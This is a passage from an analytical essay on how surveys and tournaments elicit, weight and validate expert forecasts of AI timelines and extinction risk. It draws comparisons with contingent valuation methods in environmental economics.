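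Timelines are easier to score than extinction probabilities. If someone gives a 30% chance that HLMI will exist by 2030, the organisers can pay them in 2031, provided people are still alive and still value money. Even then, a scoring rule that rewards truthful answers in theory may not produce them in practice. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson studied the binarized scoring rule, a leading method that pays forecasters with a chance of winning a prize. People reported their beliefs less truthfully when they were given information about the rule's incentives.

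### Paying people to predict each other

Nobody can pay forecasters for accurate forecasts of extinction, so some researchers reward them for predicting other forecasters' answers instead. The Forecasting Research Institute used this method, called reciprocal scoring, in the XPT. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes randomly assigning highly accurate forecasters to separate teams and rewarding each team for predicting the other's median. The organisers can score these predictions within days.

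Suppose each forecaster receives $100, minus $5 for every percentage point between her forecast and the other team's median. One forecaster believes the risk of extinction is 3%. She expects the other team to study the same evidence as carefully as she has, so her best guess at its median is also about 3%. If the median is 4%, she earns $95. She has a reason to investigate the risk because she expects the other team to investigate it too.

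The method depends on a forecaster's respect for the other team's judgement. Suppose she believes the risk is 20% but expects the other team to say 1%. If she is right about them, she earns $100 by writing 1% and only $5 by writing 20%, so the payment rewards conformity. AI experts and superforecasters in the XPT disagreed in this way, and were still far apart after months of argument. Organisers can also ask for a forecaster's own probability, but she is paid only for her prediction of the other team's answers.

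Everyone could also earn the full $100 by settling on an easy number such as 1%, without thinking about extinction. Karger and colleagues say that the rules must make such collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive. They write that reciprocal scores correlate highly with ordinary accuracy scores, at least in the short run. This suggests that the method can reward good judgement, but the evidence comes from questions with known answers. They recommend treating reciprocal scores warily, as imperfect substitutes for scores based on real outcomes.

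Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004 to reward honest opinions even when they are unpopular. Respondents give their own answer and predict how many other people will give each answer. They earn more if their answer is more common than people predicted and if their own predictions are accurate.

The method relies on people's tendency to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose that a survey asks whether the chance of extinction by AI is at least 10%. Researchers who think so expect 40% of their colleagues to say yes, and researchers who disagree expect only 20% to do so. Consider what each side expects to happen:

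| The respondent's real opinion | Share she expects to say yes | Average prediction she expects |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | (0.4 × 40%) + (0.6 × 20%) = 28% |
| No | 20% | (0.2 × 40%) + (0.8 × 20%) = 24% |

The first researcher expects yes to be more common than predicted, so a yes should pay her best. The second expects yes to be less common than predicted, which makes no her best answer. (Prelec's formula uses logarithms and a geometric average, but both researchers would reach the same conclusions.)

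Prelec's proof requires each respondent to assume that most other people are answering honestly. A voter under Carson and Groves's conditions needs no such assumption, since her best vote is the same whatever others do. Prelec's proof also requires a large sample, and people who hold the same opinion must draw the same conclusions from it about everyone else. The reward must also outweigh any wish to influence policy.

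Some evidence suggests that the method can change what researchers admit. In 2012 Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec reported a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices, such as leaving out inconvenient results. Some of the psychologists were told that a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were, as scored by the truth serum. They admitted to more of these practices than the others did. It is unclear how much the formula contributed, because people may have become more candid just from hearing that honesty would help a charity.

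AI Impacts could run the same comparison on its extinction question. If researchers offered the truth serum gave different probabilities from those who weren't, the usual answers probably don't reflect what researchers believe. But publishing the results of earlier surveys weakens the incentive to answer honestly. Anyone who has read that 47% of ESPAI respondents gave at least 10% in 2023 may predict 47% again, whatever their own view. If everyone does so, respondents have no reason to expect either answer, at least 10% or less than 10%, to be more common than predicted, and honesty no longer earns a better expected reward.

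## Who answers, who refuses, and how are the answers combined?

Rewarding honesty has no effect on people who don't answer. Some households refuse to put a price on a coast, and about 17,000 of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take its survey.

### Zeros that aren't values

One household may write $0 for escort ships because it doesn't care about the coast, and another because it thinks the oil company should pay. The second answer, which economists call a protest response, doesn't show what the ships are worth to the household. Economists usually identify protests by asking people why they offered nothing. They treat "I can't afford it" as a genuine zero and "the government should pay" as a protest.

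Protest answers are common in environmental valuation surveys. Meyerhoff and Liebe (2010), in *Determinants of protest responses in environmental valuation*, gathered 254 samples from 157 studies. According to Frey and Pirscher (2019), in *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation*, researchers had classified an average of 18% of the answers in those samples as protests, with a maximum of 59%.

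*Valuing an urban marathon as a public sport service* shows how much the treatment of protest responses can matter. Of 1,250 people surveyed about Seoul's international marathon, 829 offered some money and 421 offered none. The researchers classified 180 of the 421 as protesters, who objected to paying through taxes or distrusted the local government, and left them out. Suppose the 829 offered $10 on average. The mean is then $7.75 for the 1,070 people who remain, but $6.63, about 14% lower, if the protesters are included as zeros.

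Classifying the answers also takes judgement. The study lists not having enough money among the reasons for the excluded answers, but Frey and Pirscher give it as a sign of a genuine zero.

An analyst who drops protesters assumes that they value the good about as much as everyone else. Meyerhoff, Mørkbak and Olsen (2014) warn in *A Meta-study Investigating the Sources of Protest Behaviour in Stated Preference Surveys* that this biases the sample if some kinds of people protest more than others. Counting them as zeros instead treats an objection to a tax as indifference to the good. Leamer and Lustig point out in *Inferences from stated preference surveys* that protesters who ignore the benefits of a plan lower the estimate. Some researchers keep them anyway, as in *Cognition of agriculture waste and payments for a circular agriculture model*, a study of Chinese farmers.

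People who offer money can also object to the survey. Frey and Pirscher asked all 1,335 respondents to a German survey on farm animal welfare for their reasons, and classified 32% as protesters. Most of the protesters had offered a positive amount. This helps explain why keeping protesters in the sample raised the estimate by 46% in one study Frey and Pirscher cite and lowered it in others.

The NOAA panel wanted surveys to offer a "no answer" option as well as yes and no, and interviewers to ask those who chose it why. In 1998 Richard Carson and colleagues tested a similar option, "would not vote", in a repeat of the Exxon Valdez survey. When they counted the people who chose it as voting no, the results matched those of a group who could only vote yes or no. Counting them as no is also cautious, because it can only lower the estimated value.

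### Protests among AI researchers

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of experts when machines would be able to do most human jobs. Their invitation to the most cited AI researchers asked for a reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI, refused. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports, with his permission, that he called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time".

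Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 other people who had not replied, and three answered. Two of the three expected human-level machines earlier than was typical for their group, and the third gave a date between the group's median and its mean. These answers provide no evidence that refusers expect later dates, but three people are too few to rule it out, and people who answer after a reminder may have little in common with Dreyfus.

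Thomas Dietterich's refusal of ESPAI was also a protest. He told Scientific American that many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and objected that respondents had to assume in some of them that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be built. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers who want her to do more work. Her nonresponse is therefore not evidence of her view of the survey, although she does criticize it, for example for omitting the main conferences on AI ethics.

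The economists' procedure would work well in an AI survey, which could let people decline to give a probability, ask them why, and report how many declined and for what reasons. But the survey's organisers would have no cautious way to fill in the missing answers. Recording 0% for Dietterich, for example, would attribute to him a belief he didn't express.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and discard a real belief as if it were a refusal. Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which human-level machines would be 90% likely, and 28 of their 170 respondents ticked "never" instead of naming a year. The published median of 2075 leaves these people out. Counting "never" as later than any year would move the median to about the 60th percentile of the years named, so 2075 is probably too early.

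### What can a 15% response rate show?

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took the 2023 survey. According to the AI Impacts FAQ, a review of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but closer to 10% for surveys sent to as many people as this one. A critic commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a post announcing the results, replied that leading medical journals expect a response rate of at least 60%.

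Of those who answered the basic extinction question, 47% gave a probability of at least 10%. With a response rate of 15%, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 7% (47% of 15%), if all the nonrespondents would have given less than 10%, to 92%, if they all would have given at least 10%. Even 7% is enough to refute the claim that nobody in the field is worried, but a statement about the typical researcher depends on who didn't respond and why.

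AI Impacts tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they took part. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so hardly anyone left because of the questions about extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the survey left without answering anything, but they saw at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

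People who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, which is even better evidence. They probably resemble the many researchers who ignored the email, but they tell us less about convinced sceptics such as Dietterich.

A tiny informal poll suggested to AI Impacts that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions, though Katja Grace thinks this unlikely. Such people would make up 8.5% of everyone invited. If they would all have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents would have answered as participants did, the median for the whole group would be at about the 45th percentile of the actual answers, which Grace reports is still 5%.

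In a comment under Grace's post, Paul Christiano estimated the possible bias another way. He supposed that 40% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and that researchers worried about AI were three times as likely to respond as the rest. The true share would then be about 20%. He thought a threefold difference was implausible, because the invitation was vague and response rates differed by a factor of only about 1.5 at most between demographic groups, such as junior and senior authors. He also pointed out that a biased sample affects comparisons between questions or years less than it affects the individual estimates.

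Some known biases would make the reported risk too low. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely as the average person to respond, and those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Women were 66% as likely to respond and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers.

Mitchell suspects that surveys like this attract junior people, who get less email. An earlier survey of machine-learning researchers, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), supports her guess, since its respondents had published less, or less influential, work than the people who didn't reply. Higher payments may not attract busier researchers, since the response rate if anything fell when Grace offered $100.

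### The one thing that worries researchers most

A larger survey seems to contradict ESPAI. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the 3,718 written answers mentioned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 8.8% for misinformation, report O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*

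O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors. Of these, 7,595 started the survey, 5,318 finished it, and 4,260 remained in the analysis. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%, counting only the people in the analysis. Both are well below ESPAI's 15%, and the team paid nobody to take part, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

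But the two results would be compatible even if every researcher had answered both surveys. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may think fake news is certain to spread widely, and name that as the greater worry. Someone else may give extinction a 0.1% chance and still name it as the greater worry, because nothing could be worse. Similarly, few American households would call an Alaskan oil spill their greatest worry, yet many would pay to prevent one.

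How the answers are sorted also matters. Another 4.0% concerned alignment and control (keeping AI systems in line with human values and under human control), and 1.0% concerned disempowerment. ESPAI's extinction questions could cover all three categories. Together, the categories account for at most 8.4% of answers, since some answers fell under more than one.

Ananya Karanam, a member of the team, wrote about the results in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, whose headline includes the answer "Our survey suggests not". The data support a narrower conclusion, that extinction is the biggest worry for few researchers. Karanam acknowledges in the article that the 3% figure doesn't tell the full story. She values the answers as evidence of how researchers perceive risks today, not as predictions.

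O'Donovan and colleagues also object that asking experts for a probability hides how varied and uncertain their views are. A median reported alone does hide this, but readers can see it in the individual probabilities. Open questions have a different advantage, which is that respondents can raise concerns the organisers never thought of.

### Audiences that chose themselves

People who care about a subject can answer very differently from the public. Puri, Levers and Pradhananga (2026), in *Economic benefits of aquatic invasive species management in freshwater systems*, asked two groups in Minnesota about a tax to fight invasive species such as zebra mussels. Ordinary households would pay $35 to $40 a year, while people who had signed up for emails from an organisation that campaigns for lakes would pay $64 to $75.

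Self-selection may have a much larger effect on estimates of AI risk:

| Group | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, ESPAI 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience at a Harvard book talk, March 2026 | 89 | about 50% | 50.5% |

The safety leaders were about to attend a summit on existential risk, and the table includes only those who let the organisers publish their answers. The Harvard audience had come to hear Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and answered before he spoke. Their median rose to about 70% after the event.

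The wording accounts for some of these differences. The Harvard respondents were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and they chose from ranges instead of filling in a blank. The safety leaders estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 from any cause, not just AI. Both groups also answered more than two years after ESPAI's respondents, and AI had improved a great deal in the meantime.

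Greater knowledge doesn't seem to explain the Harvard numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave much the same probabilities as people who didn't. Both groups had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. If ESPAI had drawn its respondents in the same way, its median would be useless as a description of the field.

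### Whose beliefs should count?

A contingent valuation survey needs a representative sample because everyone's preferences count. The lake campaigners know more about zebra mussels than most people in Minnesota, but that doesn't entitle them to set the value for the whole state.

A forecast doesn't need a representative sample. The sample should represent AI researchers if the aim is to learn what they think, but ten well-informed people with good judgement may be more useful than 2,778 typical authors for estimating how dangerous AI is. A low response rate would even improve the forecast if the people who didn't respond knew least.

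It is hard to decide who is well informed. The least concerned experts in Field's survey knew the least about safety research, which might be a reason to give their answers less weight. But people who think the danger is small rarely specialise in studying it, so a panel of safety specialists would exclude most sceptics.

Müller and Bostrom's survey shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI, gave an "extremely bad" long-run outcome a mean probability of 24%, compared with 8% among the most cited AI researchers. The conference participants had thought more about human-level machines, while the most cited researchers had achieved more in the AI field of the time. The response rate was 65% among the conference participants, many of whom knew the organisers, and 29% among the most cited researchers.

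The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to weight experts by performance instead of credentials. Each expert is asked perhaps ten questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each unknown quantity, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The true value should fall below the low figure 5% of the time, between the low and middle figures 45% of the time, between the middle and high figures 45%, and above the high figure 5%.

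Cooke then compares these expected shares, p, with the shares the expert achieves, s. Over N questions, the mismatch is

D = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

where Σ means adding up the results for the four ranges. The expert's calibration score is the probability that someone whose figures were perfectly calibrated would do at least this badly by chance.

Suppose the ten true values fall 1, 4, 5 and 0 times in one expert's four ranges. Her D is about 1.5, and her score is 0.68. In an overconfident colleague's ranges they fall 3, 2, 2 and 3 times, so six of the ten lie outside the limits he gave. His D is about 15, and his score is 0.002. Cooke multiplies this score by another that rewards precision, so that experts can't get a high weight just by giving very wide ranges. Unless the colleague is much more precise, the first expert's answer to the real question will count several hundred times as much as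 his.

Environmental economists would find it strange to give some households hundreds of times more weight than others because they scored well on test questions. Weighting forecasters this way makes sense if skill at the test questions carries over to the real one. In 2008 Robert Clemen tested the method on questions that had not been used to set the weights and found no clear advantage over equal weights. Abigail Colson and Cooke found an advantage in a larger collection of studies in 2017.

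Cooke's method suits timelines better than extinction probabilities. Half of ESPAI's respondents already give dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of narrow milestones that machines may soon reach, which is nearly the form the method needs. But ten milestones aren't ten independent tests, because if AI progress speeds up, most of them will arrive early together, and anyone who happened to be optimistic will look like a skilled forecaster. For extinction, nobody can write even one test question that closely resembles the question being asked.

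### From many answers to one number

ESPAI gives every respondent equal weight, but its organisers still have to choose how to combine the answers. Economists who want the total value of a coast have little choice but to use the mean. Suppose that five households would pay $0, $10, $20, $30 and $440 for escort ships. Their total is $500, or five times the mean of $100. The median of $20 is useful for predicting a vote, since most of these households would reject a tax of $50, but multiplying it by five gives only $100. If the $440 offer is genuine, it has to count towards the total, so economists worry a lot about whether such offers are genuine.

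This reason for using the mean doesn't apply to probabilities, because nobody needs their total. But a reader who thinks each respondent is equally likely to have the right probability should still adopt the mean as their own. The median is the middle respondent's answer and doesn't reflect how far the other answers are from it.

Some forecasters prefer a third method, the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 20% becomes 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. To combine five answers, multiply their odds together and take the fifth root:

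combined odds = (o₁ × o₂ × o₃ × o₄ × o₅)^(1/5)

Dividing the result by one plus itself turns it back into a probability. The table compares the three methods on invented answers:

| Five answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 13.2% | 5% | 3.5% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 13.2% | 5% | 0.9% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 99% | 23.0% | 5% | 8.2% |
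| 0%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 13.2% | 5% | 0% |

The lowest answer is a thousand times smaller in the second row than in the first, which hardly changes the mean but lowers the geometric mean of odds by about three-quarters. This sensitivity is useful if the person who wrote one in a million had good reasons for it, but a defect if they only meant "very unlikely". In the last row, a single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever everyone else answered.

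ESPAI's real answers resemble the first row, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Respondents who gave less than 10% contributed at most 5.3 points to the mean, so the 47% who gave 10% or more must have averaged at least 23%. A writer could accurately report that the typical researcher says 5% or that researchers say 16% on average, but quoting only one of these figures can make the field sound calm or alarmed.

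The geometric mean of odds does not solve the problem, because some respondents answered 0% and an analyst would have to replace those zeros with a small number. If a tenth of respondents answered 0%, replacing their answers with one in a million instead of one in a thousand would halve the combined odds, even though no respondent chose either number.

### How averaging moves the timeline

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 timelines to see which steps in the calculation matter. The choice of curve fitted to each person's answers made little difference, as the combined forecast barely changed with curves that pass through every point. AI Impacts had used a type of curve that can't always pass through three points, and some of the fits were poor. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve showed 99.98%.

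The method of averaging matters much more. Averaging the years themselves gives absurd results, because a forecast can't be earlier than today but can be millions of years away. Among respondents who named years for HLMI, the median wait for a 50% chance was 20 years and the mean was 1,310 years. For the full automation of labor (FAOL), the mean was about 784,000 years.

AI Impacts avoids this by averaging probabilities for each year. Its curve is still flatter than one based on medians. Suppose that 60% of researchers are sure that machines will do every job by 2060, and the other 40% are sure that they never will. The mean probability is then 60% for 2060 and every later year, while the median is 100%. The real answers about FAOL are partly split in this way, with one cluster near 0% and another near 100% for the years 2080 and 2100. As a result, the mean curve for FAOL doesn't reach 80%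 until 2843.

Adamczewski prefers the median, and he also pools the answers about HLMI and FAOL:

| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: HLMI only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Adamczewski: HLMI and FAOL, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The same survey can therefore yield a 50% chance of full automation by 2047 or by 2073. Adamczewski pooled the two questions because readers were already choosing between them. Six of the seven papers he found that cited either result gave only the earlier HLMI date. He chose the median over the mean mainly because it gives the same curve whether one takes the median of the years or of the probabilities, but he has very little confidence that it is better.

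He is much more confident that the results should show how much respondents disagree. In his pooled forecast, a quarter of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

Disagreement about extinction in the XPT was wider still. Among the 88 superforecasters who answered, the highest probability was around 100 billion times the lowest, and most of the 29 AI experts gave answers scattered between one in a thousand and near certainty. Comparing only the medians makes this look like a dispute between the two groups, when there was also wide disagreement within each. Many of these forecasters must be badly wrong, and no method of averaging can show which ones.

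## Can the answers be checked against anything outside the survey?

Events can sometimes show which forecasters are wrong, which averaging their answers can't do. Economists can similarly check survey answers about some goods against behavior, because people who value a river or a park often spend money to get there.

In 1996 Richard Carson, Nicholas Flores and two colleagues gathered 83 studies that had valued the same good both by asking people and by observing their behaviour. The studies allowed 616 comparisons. On average, the survey value was 0.89 times the value inferred from behaviour, and the median ratio was 0.75. If surveys always inflated values, the ratios should have been well above one.

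The agreement is weaker evidence that either figure is right, because inferring a value from behaviour also requires assumptions. Suppose an angler spends $20 on petrol and four hours on the road to reach a river. The trip costs him $40 if an hour of his time is worth $5, and $100 if it is worth $20. The choice of model can matter even more. Whitehead's team cut its estimate of anglers' losses from the BP spill by almost nine-tenths after correcting its model of fishing trips.

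### Votes that count

Economists have compared hypothetical payments with real ones since Peter Bohm's 1972 experiments, which *Consequentiality and contingent values* (Poe and Vossler, 2012) treats as the start of this line of research. Real referendums offer a similar test outside the laboratory.

Vossler and Kerkvliet (2003), in *A criterion validity test of the contingent valuation method*, asked residents of Corvallis, Oregon, how they would vote in a coming referendum on raising property taxes to improve the riverfront. They kept only respondents who later voted, and compared their answers with the election results by precinct. The answers matched the vote, and the two sources gave similar estimates of willingness to pay. Johnston (2006), in *Is hypothetical bias universal?*, also compared stated choices with a later binding referendum, and kept the good and the information about it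 identical in both. *Validating Hypothetical Surveys Using Binding Public Referenda* reports a test of the same design that found no evidence of hypothetical bias.

Such a match can still hide a modest bias, because in a survey of 400 voters, chance alone can easily move the share of yes votes by five percentage points in either direction.

A referendum can also test more than one price if the tax differs from person to person. Schläpfer and Hanley used such differences in the Swiss canton of Zurich, where citizens had voted on spending more public money to protect the landscape. They worked out the cost at which a voter would be indifferent to the proposal from the votes and people's tax bills, and used the result to calibrate a survey.

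Most of these checks involve goods that people use. The 1996 comparisons needed such goods because they relied on observed behaviour, and the people of Corvallis can walk along their riverfront. The dispute over contingent valuation is mainly about people who value places they will never see, like the person in Kansas who will never visit Alaska. Schläpfer and Hanley also describe the controversy as sharpest for goods with large non-use values. Their own case comes closer to testing these values, because a city dweller may vote to protect meadows she never visits, but she could still visit them. No country has asked all its citizens to vote on a tax to protect one remote coast, so the surveys are hardest to check for the goods where economists most need them.

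### Forecasts that have come due

AI forecasts need no special vote to test them, only time. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in XPT had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares those answers with the forecasts from 2022. Four of the questions were about AI progress, and the table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened:

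| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but superforecasters did so by more. The four results are closer to a single test than to four separate ones, because all four reflect language models improving faster than expected. A single test would favour the experts by only two or four to one, while four separate tests would favour them by about 65 to 1 (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7).

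Across all 38 questions, the experts had no clear advantage. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could easily produce. The experts did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts' prediction for the amount of carbon dioxide removed from the air was almost twice the superforecasters', and both were more than thirty times too high. Experts may expect more progress in their own fields than other people do, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

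Educated members of the public did much worse than either group, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, though not enough to beat extending the trend. That improvement supports quoting a combined figure from a survey.

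The rule that nothing will change did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur. Such scores can therefore mislead when used to judge forecasts of extinction. A forecaster who always said that humanity would survive another year would be right every year until extinction happened.

### A milestone expected in 2050

ESPAI has a longer history than XPT, and the forecasts from its 2016 round have had the most time to be tested. Respondents that year estimated when AI could do 32 narrow tasks, and the median answers implied that about nine would be feasible by early 2023. A count in February 2023 found that ten were. The totals were close partly because faster progress than expected in writing and programming offset slower progress than expected in games and robotics.

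The count also required debatable judgements, because ESPAI calls a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year, whether or not any laboratory wants to. For example, machines had not beaten the best human players at Angry Birds by 2023, but perhaps only because no leading laboratory had seriously tried.

In the 2023 survey, respondents expected most of the 39 tasks to become feasible within ten years. Grace and colleagues list six exceptions, shown here with the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50%:

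| Task | 50% chance by |
|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2050 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2045 |
| Carry out a machine-learning study and write a paper on it | 2042 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2040 |
| Replicate a published machine-learning study | 2035 |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 2035 |

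On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize problems, which the survey question gives as examples. The task that researchers had expected to come last of the 39 seemed to have been completed after three years instead of 27.

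The full question, which Grace and colleagues print in an appendix, is stricter than its short name suggests. The machine must choose a problem from a list and solve it "without more input from humans". MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that, by Alpöge's own account, he began with an easier version of the problem and steered the work toward one where two ideas had a chance of combining, though a key step near the end came from Claude. Because of his guidance, the proof alone doesn't meet the milestone as written. But the definition of "feasible" allows a laboratory another year of work. If a leading laboratory could remove the need for Alpöge's guidance in that time, the 50% date was 24 years too late.

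An early arrival does not by itself refute a forecast. If a task has a 50% chance of becoming feasible within 27 years, and the yearly chance is constant, it has about a 7% chance of becoming feasible in the first three:

1 − 0.5^(3/27) ≈ 0.07

With 39 tasks on the list, a few surprises of this size are to be expected, and people naturally notice the most dramatic one. The result is stronger evidence when combined with XPT's, because both surveys put mathematics too late. Grace and colleagues report that respondents expected AI to be able to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a famous open problem in mathematics, so the order of the milestones may be as unreliable as the dates.

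Respondents' record on the narrow tasks, good or bad, may also be only indirect evidence about the accuracy of their HLMI forecast, which readers care about most. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% dates for the 32 tasks that appeared in both moved earlier by an average of one year, while the date for HLMI moved earlier by 13 years. Respondents were evidently not working out the HLMI date from their dates for the tasks.

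### Which format came closer?

The published milestone dates combine answers from both of ESPAI's timing formats, so we can't attribute the error on open mathematical problems to either one. AI Impacts (2017) found that asking about fixed years also produced later dates among paid online workers, but did not know which format was more reliable.

In Adamczewski's table of raw answers about HLMI, the median respondent given fixed probabilities gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. The median respondent given fixed years put that chance at 30%. Under the quadratic scoring rule, the 50% answer loses 0.25 points whether or not HLMI arrives by 2043. The 30% answer loses 0.49 points if HLMI has arrived by then and 0.09 if it hasn't.

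If AI keeps progressing faster than people expect, the fixed-probabilities format will probably look more accurate because it produces earlier dates. This would not show that the format helps people think, since it would have looked worse for hydrogen and carbon capture, where progress was slower than forecasters expected. A fair comparison needs some fields that progressed faster than expected and some that progressed slower, or at least many kinds of AI milestones, including robotics.

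LEAP began in 2025 and has a shorter record than either survey, but many of its questions are easier to score than ESPAI's. For example, its forecast of the length of software task that AI could complete by the end of 2026 resolves this month. People are less likely to disagree about a measured task length than about what a laboratory could do if it tried.

### Agreement between methods

Forecasters also compare surveys with methods that don't depend on asking researchers. Prediction markets let people bet on dates, and compute-based models project the arrival of advanced AI from trends in processing power and investment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, reports that the central estimates from both fall in the 2030s, compared with 2047 in ESPAI. Estimates from all three methods have moved toward earlier dates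 in recent years. The review treats this shared shift as stronger evidence than any one method could give, but warns that all the methods have serious limitations.

How much stronger depends on whether the methods make separate mistakes. Suppose that three methods are equally accurate and that the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ. Together they are worth

3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent methods. If ρ is zero, they are worth three. If ρ is 0.8, they are worth about 1.15, so the second and third methods add almost nothing. A high correlation is plausible here. ESPAI respondents, market traders and people who build models all saw ChatGPT appear, and they read one another's forecasts. If ChatGPT made AI seem closer to human ability than it was, all three methods would have moved in the same wrong direction.

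The gap between the 2030s and 2047 is also hard to interpret because the dates refer to different milestones. HLMI means beating human workers at every task, while the review defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as performing most economically valuable work at human level or above, so AGI should come first. The ESPAI answers also date from 2023, and traders in the markets have had time to react to later progress.

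An economist would look at behaviour as well as bets. The closest equivalent to an angler's travel costs might be AI researchers' career and savings decisions, but these are much harder to interpret because, unlike a fishing trip, they don't have one obvious motive. A researcher who expects HLMI soon could save less because she expects everyone to be rich, or more because she expects to lose her job. One who thinks AI might kill everybody could leave the field, or join a leading laboratory in the hope of making its systems safer.

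The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish have proposed using interest rates instead. If investors expected AI either to make them much richer or to cause extinction, they would have less reason to save, and borrowers would have to offer higher rates. High rates could therefore suggest that investors expect transformative AI without showing whether they expect it to go well. Investment in data centres has the same drawback, since a company can expect to profit from powerful AI for years and still believe that it might end in disaster.

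### From capabilities to catastrophe

Outside checks work better for timelines than for willingness to pay. A forecast for 2030 meets its outcome in 2030, but the person in Kansas may never face a real choice about Alaska. The checks hardly work at all for extinction, and a good record on timelines fills only part of the gap. Ignoring disasters caused by weaker systems, the risk by 2100 is

P(catastrophe) = P(advanced AI by 2100) × P(catastrophe if advanced AI exists)

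Suppose a forecaster puts the first probability at 60% and the second at 5%, for a total risk of 3%. If several milestones arrive early, she might raise the first to 95%, which brings the total to 4.75%. Even if she became certain of the first, the total would rise only to 5%. Another forecaster who also starts with 60% for the first but puts the second at 50% would have a total of 30%. The two could agree about every benchmark and still differ by a factor of ten.

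Speed may affect the second probability too, because faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe. LEAP's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if progress to 2030 is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Someone who accepted both numbers, and ignored the panel's middle scenario, would raise her estimate from 4% to 8% if events convinced her that the chance of rapid progress was 75% rather than 25%. Milestones can therefore substantially change the estimates of people who already accept such numbers, but they don't test whether the 10% and the 2% are right.

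XPT gives more direct evidence on whether good short-run forecasters share a view of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into quarters by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Neither people who worry about AI nor sceptics can use these results to show that the best forecasters agree with them.

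A real link might still exist. Thirty-eight questions measure skill imprecisely, which makes correlations look smaller than they are. Few of the questions were about AI, so the overall score may also miss the kind of judgement that matters most. More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The answer will be some evidence about who understands the pace of AI, but not about the second probability in the formula.

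### Looking for early warnings

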